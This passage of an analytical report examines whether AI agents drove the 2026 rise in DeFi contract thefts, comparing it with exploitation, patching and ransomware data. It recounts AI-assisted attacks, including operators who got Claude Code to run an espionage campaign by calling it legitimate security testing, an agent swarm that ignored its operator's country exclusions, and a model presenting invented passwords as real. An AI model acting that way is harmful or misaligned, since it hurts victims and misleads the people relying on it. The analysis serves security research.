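More frequent and smaller thefts are roughly what one would expect as the break-even value falls, since small contracts become worth attacking as well as large ones. zkSecurity similarly argues that a target that used to take a specialist weeks may now take days, so projects that weren't worth the trouble before have become attractive.

TRM Labs gives a median theft of $219,000 for the first half of 2026, and CertiK gives $138,703. Gervais and Zhou's attacker breaks even at $6,000 with $3 scans, so a $200,000 contract is worth attacking without any further fall in the price of a scan. The change that matters is therefore the earlier switch from human specialists to agents.

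Suppose a specialist needs a week to search a contract, values that week at $5,000, and loses half the flaws he finds to a rival who exploits them first. He would break even at $10 million if he chose contracts at random and one in a thousand had a flaw, but at $200,000, close to TRM's median, if he chose suspicious ones and one in 20 did. He would choose the suspicious ones, so on these assumptions thefts of the size now typical were already just about worthwhile for a skilled human, and agents would mostly add smaller ones. Agents could also add larger thefts by giving non-specialists the same abilities.

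The most useful thefts to examine are therefore those between about $6,000 and $200,000. Half of the incidents CertiK recorded caused losses of less than $138,703, and DL News reports that hackers now pursue even a few hundred dollars. If AI scanning is responsible, the number of thefts in this range should have grown much faster than the number of larger thefts.

A falling median alone is weak evidence, because the fall began before AI agents were good at exploiting contracts. Immunefi found that the median DeFi theft fell by 75% between the 2022 peak and 2025, according to The Block. Until late 2024, Xiao and colleagues' models could exploit only about 2% of fresh contracts. Immunefi attributes the decline in losses to bounties, audit competitions and continuous checks, though it sells such services. Better protection at large projects would shrink typical thefts whether or not thieves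 had AI.

The total taken through contract flaws fits the theory less well. If attackers had kept robbing large contracts and also begun robbing small ones, the total should have risen. Hacken found that it fell by two thirds, from $263 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $88 million in the same quarter of 2026. One very large theft in 2025 could account for the difference, or the large contracts may have had few flaws left that an agent could find.

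Public records contain only the attacks that worked. Nobody outside the criminal groups knows how many contracts they scanned, what they spent, or how often an exploit failed, so we can't calculate the incidence rate or a thief's profit from these records. They also leave out flaws that honest researchers found first. Immunefi says it paid about $13.5 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026. Its monthly count of prevented threats was 339 in May, 317 in June and 374 in July, which is at most a slight increase. We might expect a steeper increase if AI had made flaws much easier for everyone to find, although zkSecurity says that bounty programmes are struggling with duplicates and worthless AI-written reports.

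AI probably contributed to the rise in contract thefts, mainly because price changes should have reduced thefts and the increase was too quick for the other causes to explain easily. How much it contributed is very uncertain. TRM's figures suggest that the rise was under way by the first quarter of 2026, and PeckShield's figures suggest that it sped up in April. If AI was a main cause, agents began to do noticeable damage in DeFi within about six months of first exploiting most fresh contracts in laboratory tests.

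## The record of attacks on ordinary software

Thefts from smart contracts appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can count them. A company that finds an intruder in its network may tell only its lawyers, its insurer and the investigators it hires. Figures on attacks against ordinary software therefore come mostly from security firms' cases or from criminals' claims about their victims. Three kinds of figures go back far enough to compare with the rise in DeFi thefts, which sped up around April 2026 according to PeckShield's counts. They cover how soon attackers exploit a flaw, how long owners take to install the fix, and how much attackers earn.

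### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has the longest series of data on the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack, counting only flaws that attackers exploited. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

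The average time from patch to exploit can mislead, because a few early attacks pull it down. If attackers exploit eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it, the average is −7 days, even though an owner who patched quickly could have fixed eight of the ten in time.

Most of the fall came before AI agents could write exploits. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the investment firm a16z, gives averages of 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023, and notes that state groups and ransomware gangs were already attacking internet-facing equipment before patches came out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the summary of Mandiant's annual report, does not attribute the breaches of 2025 to AI. The shift in this measure therefore came years before the shift in DeFi thefts and had other causes.

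The security firm VulnCheck measures how soon attackers exploit a flaw from the day its CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, is published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that about 24% of exploited flaws in 2024 and 29% in 2025 had been attacked by that day. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share fell back to 23% in the first half of 2026. But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack also fell, from 120 days to 80. Attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, so the shorter median probably reflects faster attacks on flaws that were already more than a month old.

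Other firms give much shorter times. In the security firm Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the firms track different flaws, and their lists do differ widely. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 on its own list and 82 on that of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins, which other lists may leave out.

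The best evidence of a change in 2026 comes from Google's researchers, who counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). The monthly rate rose from about 11 to 18. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11, so more than half of the increase seems to have come from flaws that already had a patch. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, four times the monthly rate.

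The researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to work out what a patch repaired by comparing the program before and after it. Rescorla raised the same worry about disclosure, but AI would automate the slow part of the work. This would also explain why the share of attacks that came before publication didn't rise. But Google gives no direct evidence that AI caused the increase, and yearly averages can't show whether the increase began before or after April.

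### How long owners take to install the fix

After a vendor releases a patch, each owner still has to install it. CyberScoop reports figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covered more than 13,000 organizations and the flaws on CISA's list. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

The 43-day median probably understates how long owners take to fix flaws. If they fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, the median presumably covers only that quarter, because the rest have no completion date. Verizon also relies on Qualys, a security company that contributed more than a billion repair records (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Organizations that pay a company to track their flaws are likely to patch faster than a small clinic with no list of its own computers.

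*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a study by Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws. This median and Verizon's come from different data, so they don't show that patching takes twice as long as it did at the time of Verizon's study.

Patching slowed before DeFi thefts jumped, and AI-found flaws can't be the main reason it slowed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six months later. A simpler explanation is that the typical organization had more flaws on CISA's list to fix.

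CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to Garrity. If an owner takes six weeks to fix a published flaw, then during that time it is much like a flaw in a smart contract that nobody can change.

### From a flaw to a ransom

A flaw in software such as a remote-access server gives one group of attackers control of a single machine. They often pass this access to a second group that specializes in extortion. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The extortionists then move through the network, copy valuable files and may encrypt the originals. Many also destroy backups so that the victim can't restore the files.

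Next they send a demand and negotiate. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, so most of these crimes do involve a blockchain, but only after the victim has agreed to pay. The gang then has to launder the money, for example by moving it through many addresses and exchanges before cashing it out. These steps give defenders time. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder was in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, whereas a DeFi thief can have the money after a single transaction.

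The best evidence on how well attackers turn exploits into money comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims of extortion. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows five campaigns by a gang called CL0P. Each time, the gang obtained a zero-day in a product that many organizations use to store or transfer files, copied as much data as it could before anyone noticed, and then threatened to publish each organization's data.

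| Product and year | Organizations affected | Estimated share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |

The fifth campaign targeted Oracle's business software in 2025. The stolen data was sensitive, and victims had trouble working out what had been taken. Coveware expected this to help the attackers, but few victims even replied to the gang.

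The exploits worked in all five campaigns, so a shortage of exploits can't explain the decline in the payment rate. For a while, the gang could make up for refusals by attacking more victims. If 2.5% of MOVEit victims paid, the gang would have received 50 to 75 payments, compared with about 25 from Accellion. By 2024, Coveware knew of no payments even among several hundred victims. Its figures cover only victims who hired it, and others may have paid quietly, but the decline is too large for that alone to explain.

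Victims had good reasons to stop paying. Paying doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach, and nobody can check whether a gang has deleted its copy of the data. In 2026, leaked internal chats from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. A DeFi thief doesn't need the victim to pay, because the stolen tokens are worth their market price.

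The size of payments has no clear trend. The table uses figures from February's article and from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The rows for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 are calculated from Coveware's percentage changes.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 |
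| Q2 2026 | $1,864,000 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,000 | $400,000 |

Between the last two quarters, the average ransom payment nearly halved while the median almost tripled. A few large settlements can shift the average, and both figures are volatile because the number of payments is modest. The share of victims who pay is steadier, and Coveware puts it at a little over 20%, near its historic low.

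Figures from GuidePoint, another security firm, allow a rough estimate of income per victim. In the third quarter of 2025, half of its negotiation clients paid, at an average of $240,000. A year later, 21% paid, at an average of $321,000, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). Averaged over all clients, including those that paid nothing, payments fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. But GuidePoint had only 29 such clients in the latest quarter, so about six of them paid, and its cases tend to be severe.

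Exploit prices would be a more direct sign of whether AI has made exploits cheap. Ezra and Zhang say brokers have paid from thousands to millions of dollars per exploit, and Coveware mentions reports that the Accellion exploit sold for a few hundred thousand. But the trade is secret, and the price lists some brokers publish are offers, which may differ from what they pay. The lists also mostly cover phones and browsers, where better defences could raise prices even while AI lowers the cost of developing exploits.

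### Which victims are worth attacking

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm despite poor security. They argued that an attacker usually can't tell in advance which victims will be profitable, so those few must bring in enough to cover the cost of attacking all the others. For example, suppose one mailbox in a thousand contains a secret worth $2,000, and searching a mailbox takes $10 of a criminal's time. Searching a thousand would cost $10,000 and bring in only $2,000, so criminals don't search them, and the valuable mailbox stays safe even with a weak password.

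Stealing from mailboxes is a harder version of Gervais and Zhou's fishing game. A DeFi thief can skip contracts that hold little money, but a mailbox thief has to break in and read the mail before he knows what is there.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models remove much of this cost. If a model can search a mailbox for ten cents, searching the thousand mailboxes costs $100 and the attack is profitable. They gave a model the publicly released emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Without human help, it found signs that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. They also expected attackers to target software with only a few thousand users, since a model can look for easy flaws in many small products as cheaply as a person can look for a hard one in a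 big product.

The two papers are compatible. Florêncio and Herley explain why so many weak targets have been safe, and Carlini and his co-authors say that this explanation depended on the cost of human attention. The Enron test shows that a model can find a secret, but not that anyone would pay to keep it quiet. Coveware's figures suggest that getting victims to pay is now harder than finding the secret. In the earlier formula, models may lower the conversion cost k while wary victims lower m, the share of the damage that the attacker receives. If both fall tenfold, the floor, k/m, does not change.

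Models could still help attackers get paid by finding the file in a stolen collection that would ruin a company. A gang that knows which file that is can make a more frightening threat than one that has only copied everything. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption, because a hospital that can't open its records has a stronger reason to pay than one that only fears embarrassment.

### Whether anything changed after April 2026

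Ransomware victim counts reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, just after DeFi thefts jumped. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point counted 2,830 victims, while GuidePoint counted 2,760. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research site Comparitech counted 2,627. These totals agree much better than the DeFi counts, probably because the firms read the same websites, where gangs name their victims.

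Gangs name victims mainly to punish those who haven't paid, so the counts rise when fewer victims pay. If gangs attack 4,000 organizations and 40% pay, they might list the other 2,400. If only 20% pay, they might list 3,200, a third more, even though the number of attacks is the same. The record is therefore weak evidence that attacks became more common, and even weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

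None of the three series has a clear turning point in spring 2026. Exploitation sped up and patching slowed down before then, and payments vary too much to tell. Google's count of exploited flaws that already had patches is the most promising place to look for a turning point. A monthly version, limited to a fixed set of widely used products, could be compared fairly with PeckShield's monthly count of thefts.

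### Attacks carried out with AI

The first well-documented case came before the jump in DeFi. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September. The operators told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The group mostly used standard hacking tools. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

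In May 2026, Google's researchers described the first zero-day exploit that they attributed to AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Criminals had written it to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The researchers were highly confident that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The code was laid out as neatly as a textbook example and cited a severity score that did not exist. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims at once, but their mistakes probably disrupted the plan. Google alerted the vendor.

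Around the same time, attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into water infrastructure that serves more than five million people in and around Monterrey, Mexico. The case appears in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by the formal verification company Galois. The attempt shows that attackers are willing to use commercial models against water infrastructure, but it is weak evidence that the models can operate the pumps. The AI Security Institute's first Cooling Tower trials also left that ability untested.

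The most worrying case so far began on 31 August. According to Ezra and Zhang, who draw on the monitoring firm GreyNoise, one operator used a few hundred agents to attack PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing. The agents built a test lab and wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting from nothing. The next morning they compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator used a cheap model that anyone can download, and the agents ignored his list of 28 countries to avoid.

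This is close to what Carlini and his co-authors predicted, since schools used to be too small to be worth a skilled attacker's time. Nobody has reported how much the operator earned, so the campaign doesn't show whether such attacks are profitable. It came about five months after DeFi thefts jumped, which matches the interval between the laboratory milestones. However, one campaign can't establish a lag, and the espionage that Anthropic detected came seven months before the jump.

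Attackers now seem to be building this method into reusable tools. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that in November, Google and Mandiant found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. Laurente-Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that the framework's makers designed it to study security patches and write exploits from them.

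Confirmed use of AI is still uncommon. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports it in 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. The true share is probably higher, since AI use is as hard to prove here as in DeFi. Many attackers also don't need AI. For example, Coveware warns law firms about gangs that phone senior partners and talk them into handing over their files.

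The strongest models were not widely available during most of this period either. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months. Figures that end in June or September provide little evidence about what happens after that.

### Attackers who don't need the money

Break-even values don't apply to a state that attacks a power grid or a ministry for military or political reasons. Such an attacker has no ransom to negotiate or money to launder, and may not want the victim to notice the attack. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, and the BRICKSTORM malware family remained on network equipment for nearly 400 days.

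Some of the most harmful attacks on record earned very little. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, as Ezra and Zhang recount. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days earlier. NotPetya followed weeks later and did more than $10 billion in damage, but it would count as a failure under a profit model. It looked like ransomware but gave its victims no working way to recover their files. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

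States are probably limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by money. The campaign Anthropic reported suggests that agents can ease this shortage by letting a few operators work on dozens of targets. DeFi thefts would give little warning of such state attacks, since an intelligence service has no reason to wait until its attacks are profitable. North Korea is a partial exception, because it steals cryptocurrency for revenue.

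### Repairs and the backlog

Defenders have used the same models to repair software. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 flaws in Firefox. Galois reports that, with Mythos and other models, Mozilla found and fixed 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Shi and colleagues had counted 1,630 over nine years. The counting rules may differ slightly, but fixing about a quarter as many in one month is much faster.

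How much this helps depends on how many flaws are left, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If Mozilla finds far fewer bugs next year with a better AI model, that would suggest Firefox is running out of flaws that such models can find.

Other projects have been slower to turn findings into repairs. Garrity tracked the 23,019 findings that Anthropic announced in May. Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures had not grown beyond its original 1,611 entries, and only 126 findings had led to a published CVE. More than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline, which VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives as 90 days.

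Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only one of the 126 flaws. Of the 1,061 flaws that he could attribute to AI from any source, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all new flaws. He concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that people have overhyped it.

This fairly describes the first half of 2026, but the counts are a poor measure of what AI can do for attackers. Defenders found these flaws and mostly kept them secret until there was a patch, so we would expect a low rate of exploitation if they succeeded. Criminals don't publish lists of the flaws they find with AI. Google's researchers point out that the number of CVEs also understates repairs, since cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE.

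Publishing a flaw also puts software owners at risk until they patch it. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. According to Markovic, one group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. An owner who took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports, would have been exposed to all six groups for more than a month.

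The institutions that sort software flaws for everyone else are struggling with the volume. Monthly CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the same research, mentions a projection of 96,000 for the year. *Security Stagflation* (Center for Internet Security) reports that since April the US National Vulnerability Database has prioritized flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. The database still lists other flaws, but no longer schedules the extra analysis that software owners use to decide what to patch first.

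In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan expect defenders to win eventually where patching is easy, such as in phones, browsers and the big internet services. They worry more about cars, electrical transformers and industrial equipment that owners rarely update, and they recommend putting such systems behind strict firewalls. Ezra and Zhang describe attacks in autumn 2026 on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates. The weaknesses had been public for months, so finding them sooner would have helped only owners who disconnected or replaced the controllers.

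## Comparisons inside DeFi that remove one difference at a time

Some DeFi projects lack just one of the features that set smart contracts apart from ordinary software. For example, their developers may have kept the source code private or kept the power to pause the contract. If thieves do as well against these projects as against the rest, the missing feature probably isn't what makes DeFi easy to rob.

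### Contracts without published source

Truebit, a company that handles costly computations for other crypto projects, had a contract on Ethereum since 2021 but had not published its source code. In January 2026 a thief took 8,535 ether from Truebit, worth $26.4 million according to The Record. The contract sold and bought back Truebit's token at prices set by a formula. It was written in an old version of Solidity, in which a number that grows too large wraps round to a small one, like a car's odometer. The thief ordered so many tokens that the price wrapped round to almost nothing, then sold them back for ether.

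Chainalysis found five thefts from contracts without published source code over about six months, with total losses of at least $36.7 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*. By Chainalysis's count, Truebit lost $26.2 million, Trusted Volumes $5.9 million, Aperture Finance $3.2 million and Ekubo $1.4 million. These four losses add up to the total, so the fifth theft must have been very small.

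DeFi lost more than $1 billion in the same period, mostly from published-source contracts, but much of that came from stolen keys and attacks on bridges, where publishing the contract's source makes little difference. CertiK attributed only $151.6 million of losses in the first half of 2026 to code flaws. If the two firms' figures are comparable, the $36.7 million lost from contracts with hidden source is nearly a quarter of that. To tell whether such contracts are safer per dollar, we would also need to know how much money they hold.

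Chainalysis suspects that AI is making these thefts easier. A decompiler turns bytecode back into something closer to source, and a language model can then search the result for mistakes. The Truebit thief had carried out a smaller exploit days earlier, which suggests systematic scanning. However, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited the "truebit" contract in Cheng and colleagues' tests, and both models came out after the theft. An agent working alone in January would probably have failed, though a skilled thief could have used one for part of the work.

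Huang and colleagues' tests of DeLLMGuard allow a better comparison because they used the same contracts with and without published source. Three agents each had one 45-minute attempt to find the flaw in each of 387 contracts that thieves had robbed. The agents fully explained the flaw in 23.5% of attempts when the source was published and in about 9.6% when only the bytecode was available.

DeLLMGuard keeps the source public but makes it harder to find. It publishes the source at the address of a "factory", a contract that creates the working contract, and can put a forwarding contract in front of the working one. An agent that starts from the public address has to trace these links before it can read the source. The agents' success rate fell to 6.6%, lower than when the source was hidden altogether.

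The table gives each model's success rate on the 341 contracts that didn't already use a proxy. The dollar figures are Huang and colleagues' minimum cost estimates divided by the number of flaws the model explained correctly.

| Model | Source published | Source hidden | DeLLMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0%, $1.05 per flaw | 13.5%, $7.72 | 12.9%, $6.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2%, $0.44 | 9.1%, $1.47 | 3.5%, $4.12 |
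| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4%, $2.95 | 7.3%, $7.78 | 3.2%, $15.95 |

Hiding the source therefore made each flaw about three to seven times as expensive to find. All of these contracts had flaws, so a real search would cost much more. If one contract in a thousand is flawed and sound contracts cost as much to scan as flawed ones, finding a flaw with GPT-5.5 would cost about $440 with the source and $1,470 without it. The extra $1,030 or so would do little to deter an attacker who hoped to find another contract like Truebit's.

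The test may also exaggerate the benefit of hiding source, because the thefts were public and a model might recognize a contract from names that appear in its source but not in its bytecode. An attacker could get around DeLLMGuard with a short script that always looks up a contract's creator and downloads the contract's source, although no agent requested the source from the factory in 1,161 attempts. Explaining the defence to the agents raised GPT-5.5's success rate only from 3.5% to 9.4%, and GLM 5.2's fell slightly.

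Hiding a contract's source code also keeps away people who would report flaws. Chainalysis notes that bug bounties often exclude contracts without published source, and that outside researchers rarely study them. A proprietary software vendor can avoid this problem by hiring auditors and paying bounties.

Proprietary programs that run on the customer's computer are the closest match to these contracts, since attackers can obtain the compiled code of both. The programs are usually far larger than a contract, so working without source should slow an agent more. Software that runs only on a vendor's servers is better hidden, because attackers can't download even the compiled code. Keeping code secret should therefore delay AI attackers in ordinary software, but Truebit is a reason not to rely on secrecy for years.

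Code that is merely hard to understand may be losing its protection too. zkSecurity argues that advanced cryptographic software used to have an "accidental shelter", because few attackers understood it and simpler targets often held more money. zkSecurity's own AI tools have since found flaws in several such programs, including CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptography library.

### Code that nobody can change

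The Balancer theft of November 2025 comes close to a controlled test of unchangeable code. Balancer's developers had set a deadline for each pool, after which they could no longer pause it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that the thief succeeded against the version 5 pools, whose deadline had passed, while the team could still pause the version 6 pools and did so after a monitoring service detected the attack.

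The two versions may have differed in other ways, and the thief may have started with the pools that nobody could pause. But comparing two versions gives better evidence than comparing unrelated projects.

But a pause usually comes too late to stop the first theft. In 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon checked in detail, people who held the emergency keys took a median of about 30 minutes to act, committees took roughly 60–90 minutes, and full votes took days or weeks. An attack that finishes in one transaction leaves no time for any of them. After a thief emptied one of the DeFi service Cork's markets in May 2025, its team paused the remaining markets within roughly an hour.

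Aztec Connect shows what a pause could and could not have saved. Aztec Labs developed this service for private transactions on Ethereum and retired it in 2023. In April 2024 the company gave up the administrative keys, so nobody could pause or upgrade the contracts, even though some users still had money in them.

The service handled transactions in batches, each with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof covered every transaction in the batch, but the part of the contract that collected deposits checked only as many transactions as the sender declared. According to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, the attacker declared one transaction per batch and hid a fake deposit in a second transaction. The proof credited him with the deposit, but the contract never collected the money.

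On 14 June 2026 the attacker used seven fake deposits to withdraw about $2.19 million in one transaction. The security firm Blockaid had flagged his preparations six minutes earlier, and Aztec Labs identified the theft four minutes after it happened. Even with the keys, a typical 30-minute response would have been too slow to prevent this theft, but it would have stopped the attack that began the next morning, when someone with a different wallet used the same flaw to take about $88,000.

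The power to upgrade is more useful than the power to pause if somebody reports a flaw before a thief uses it. In 2023, while Aztec Labs still had the keys, it paid a $450,000 bounty for another critical flaw in the same codebase and fixed it. After it gave up the keys, it could not have fixed a similar flaw even if somebody had reported it.

An even older Aztec contract lost about $2.2 million on 17 June through a different flaw. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* explains that the developers had removed the faulty component from their codebase years earlier, but the contract on the blockchain still accepted proofs made with it. The contract was much like a device whose vendor has fixed the software but whose owner never installed the update.

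Other abandoned services suffered thefts around the same time. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* mentions a $1.34 million loss from retired pools at Raydium, another exchange. It also reports that Aztec Connect's last upgrade, in April 2024, had no external audit. A team that plans to give up the ability to fix its code has a particularly good reason to pay for an audit first.

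A much larger sum may now be at risk in Tornado Cash, which lets users deposit cryptocurrency and withdraw it to another address without revealing which deposit was theirs. Its contracts rely on zero-knowledge proofs built on the elliptic curve BN254. Molly White reported in her log of cryptocurrency failures that Ethereum Foundation researchers warned in December 2026 that BN254 should be treated as insecure. Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a "material chance" that one forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, which held about $491 million.

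Nobody can patch Tornado Cash, so the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. It didn't describe the weakness or the cost of an attack, but the warning still showed thieves where to look. The privacy services Railgun and Privacy Pools, which held about $87 million and $9 million, also use BN254.

Zellic's *BN254 security level* says that better mathematical methods had already cut the curve's estimated strength from 128 bits to about 102. That makes an attack about 67 million times easier, though it would still take an enormous amount of computation. The cryptocurrency Zcash switched to a different curve for this reason, but Tornado Cash could not.

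Software that handles the same curve, BN254, can be easy to repair. *CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) describes a flaw in how Besu, a program for taking part in the Ethereum network, processed calculations on the curve. Besu's developers fixed it in their next release. The flaw was a programming error, not a weakness in the curve, but it shows how much depends on being able to replace the code.

Owners of ordinary devices that never receive updates can disconnect them, replace them or put them behind a firewall. Nobody can put a firewall in front of a public contract, but its users can withdraw their money. Aztec Labs spent over a year urging users to do so, yet more than $4 million remained in the two contracts. Some users had probably lost access to their wallets. Owners of old industrial equipment may be just as slow to respond to warnings, so vendors shouldn't assume that an announcement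 will get every vulnerable device out of use.

Developers who can change a contract can fix flaws in its code, but attackers may steal that power. In October 2024 attackers compromised developers' wallets at the lending service Radiant Capital and took $50 million. The thieves who attacked Aztec had no administrative keys to steal. Automatic update systems in ordinary software have the same tradeoff.

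### Thefts that don't pay in full

A DeFi thief can normally keep what he takes, whereas only about a fifth of ransomware victims now pay. Some DeFi thieves do lose the money, and those cases might show how much the easy payout attracts attackers. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 have active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them fairly simply.

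The operators of these networks have sometimes recovered large sums. After the 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, Sui's operators froze $162 million, and voters with 90.9% of the network's stake supported recovering it. After the Balancer theft, Gnosis Chain's operators took about 30 days to recover $9.4 million by changing the network's rules.

In December 2026, an attacker on ApeChain, a blockchain for games, used a flaw to double his balance 28 times, from one token to 268 million. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that he moved about 138 million tokens, worth $9.87 million, to Ethereum before the team froze the other 130 million. The freeze kept him from moving nearly half of the tokens, but he still made a large profit.

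Multiplying the number of stolen tokens by their price before the theft can greatly overstate what the thief earned, because the thief may have more tokens than anyone will buy. In November 2026, someone created about 10 quadrillion tokens of a gaming project called Fusionist. Selling them crashed the price to a fraction of a cent on the blockchain where they were sold. The thief got only about $1 million at first, though one researcher later traced $1.87 million of ether to Tornado Cash.

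Victims also try to buy their money back, often by offering to let the thief keep 10% as a "bounty". A thief who cares only about money should accept if he expects to keep less than 10% by refusing, after accounting for freezes, laundering costs and the risk of prison. Most thieves probably expect to keep more. *Talking Transactions* (2025), a study of messages that people attach to Ethereum transactions, found reply rates of 15.9% for messages that offered rewards and 19.6% for those that tried to negotiate.

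Thieves have returned some very large sums, including $611 million after the 2021 attack on Poly Network. After Euler, a lending service, lost $197 million in 2023, negotiators persuaded the thief to return funds. Such sums are hard to launder and attract many investigators. The typical theft in 2026 was below $250,000, and a thief with that amount has less reason to negotiate.

Freezing and recovery take too little from thieves to change their calculations much. Elem and Talmon's 52 cases protected about $1.6 billion, equal to about a sixth of the $9.6 billion lost in the 601 incidents they considered suitable for intervention. If a thief expects to lose a sixth of his takings, his break-even value in Gervais and Zhou's model rises only from $6,000 to $7,200. The real average share lost may be different, since a few huge thefts account for most of the money, but an ordinary thief probably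 faces less risk of a freeze.

The risk of having stolen funds frozen hasn't clearly deterred thieves either. BNB Chain's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, halted the network and blacklisted addresses after a $570 million exploit in 2022. Thieves have continued to attack projects there, including Fusionist. But we can't observe the thefts that this risk prevented, and no large DeFi network routinely reverses small thefts.

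These cases therefore don't show what would happen if theft became unprofitable. The CL0P extortion campaigns are more informative because the gang's exploits kept working while victims stopped paying. Schneier's argument for human checks seems more relevant to ordinary banking than to DeFi's occasional freezes, which come only after a theft. If the payout matters as much as the economic model suggests, DeFi could lose far more money than ordinary software even after agents become equally good at attacking both.

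### Flash loans, price feeds and shared components

Composability lets a thief fund an attack with a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. If the thief can't repay, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks almost nothing.

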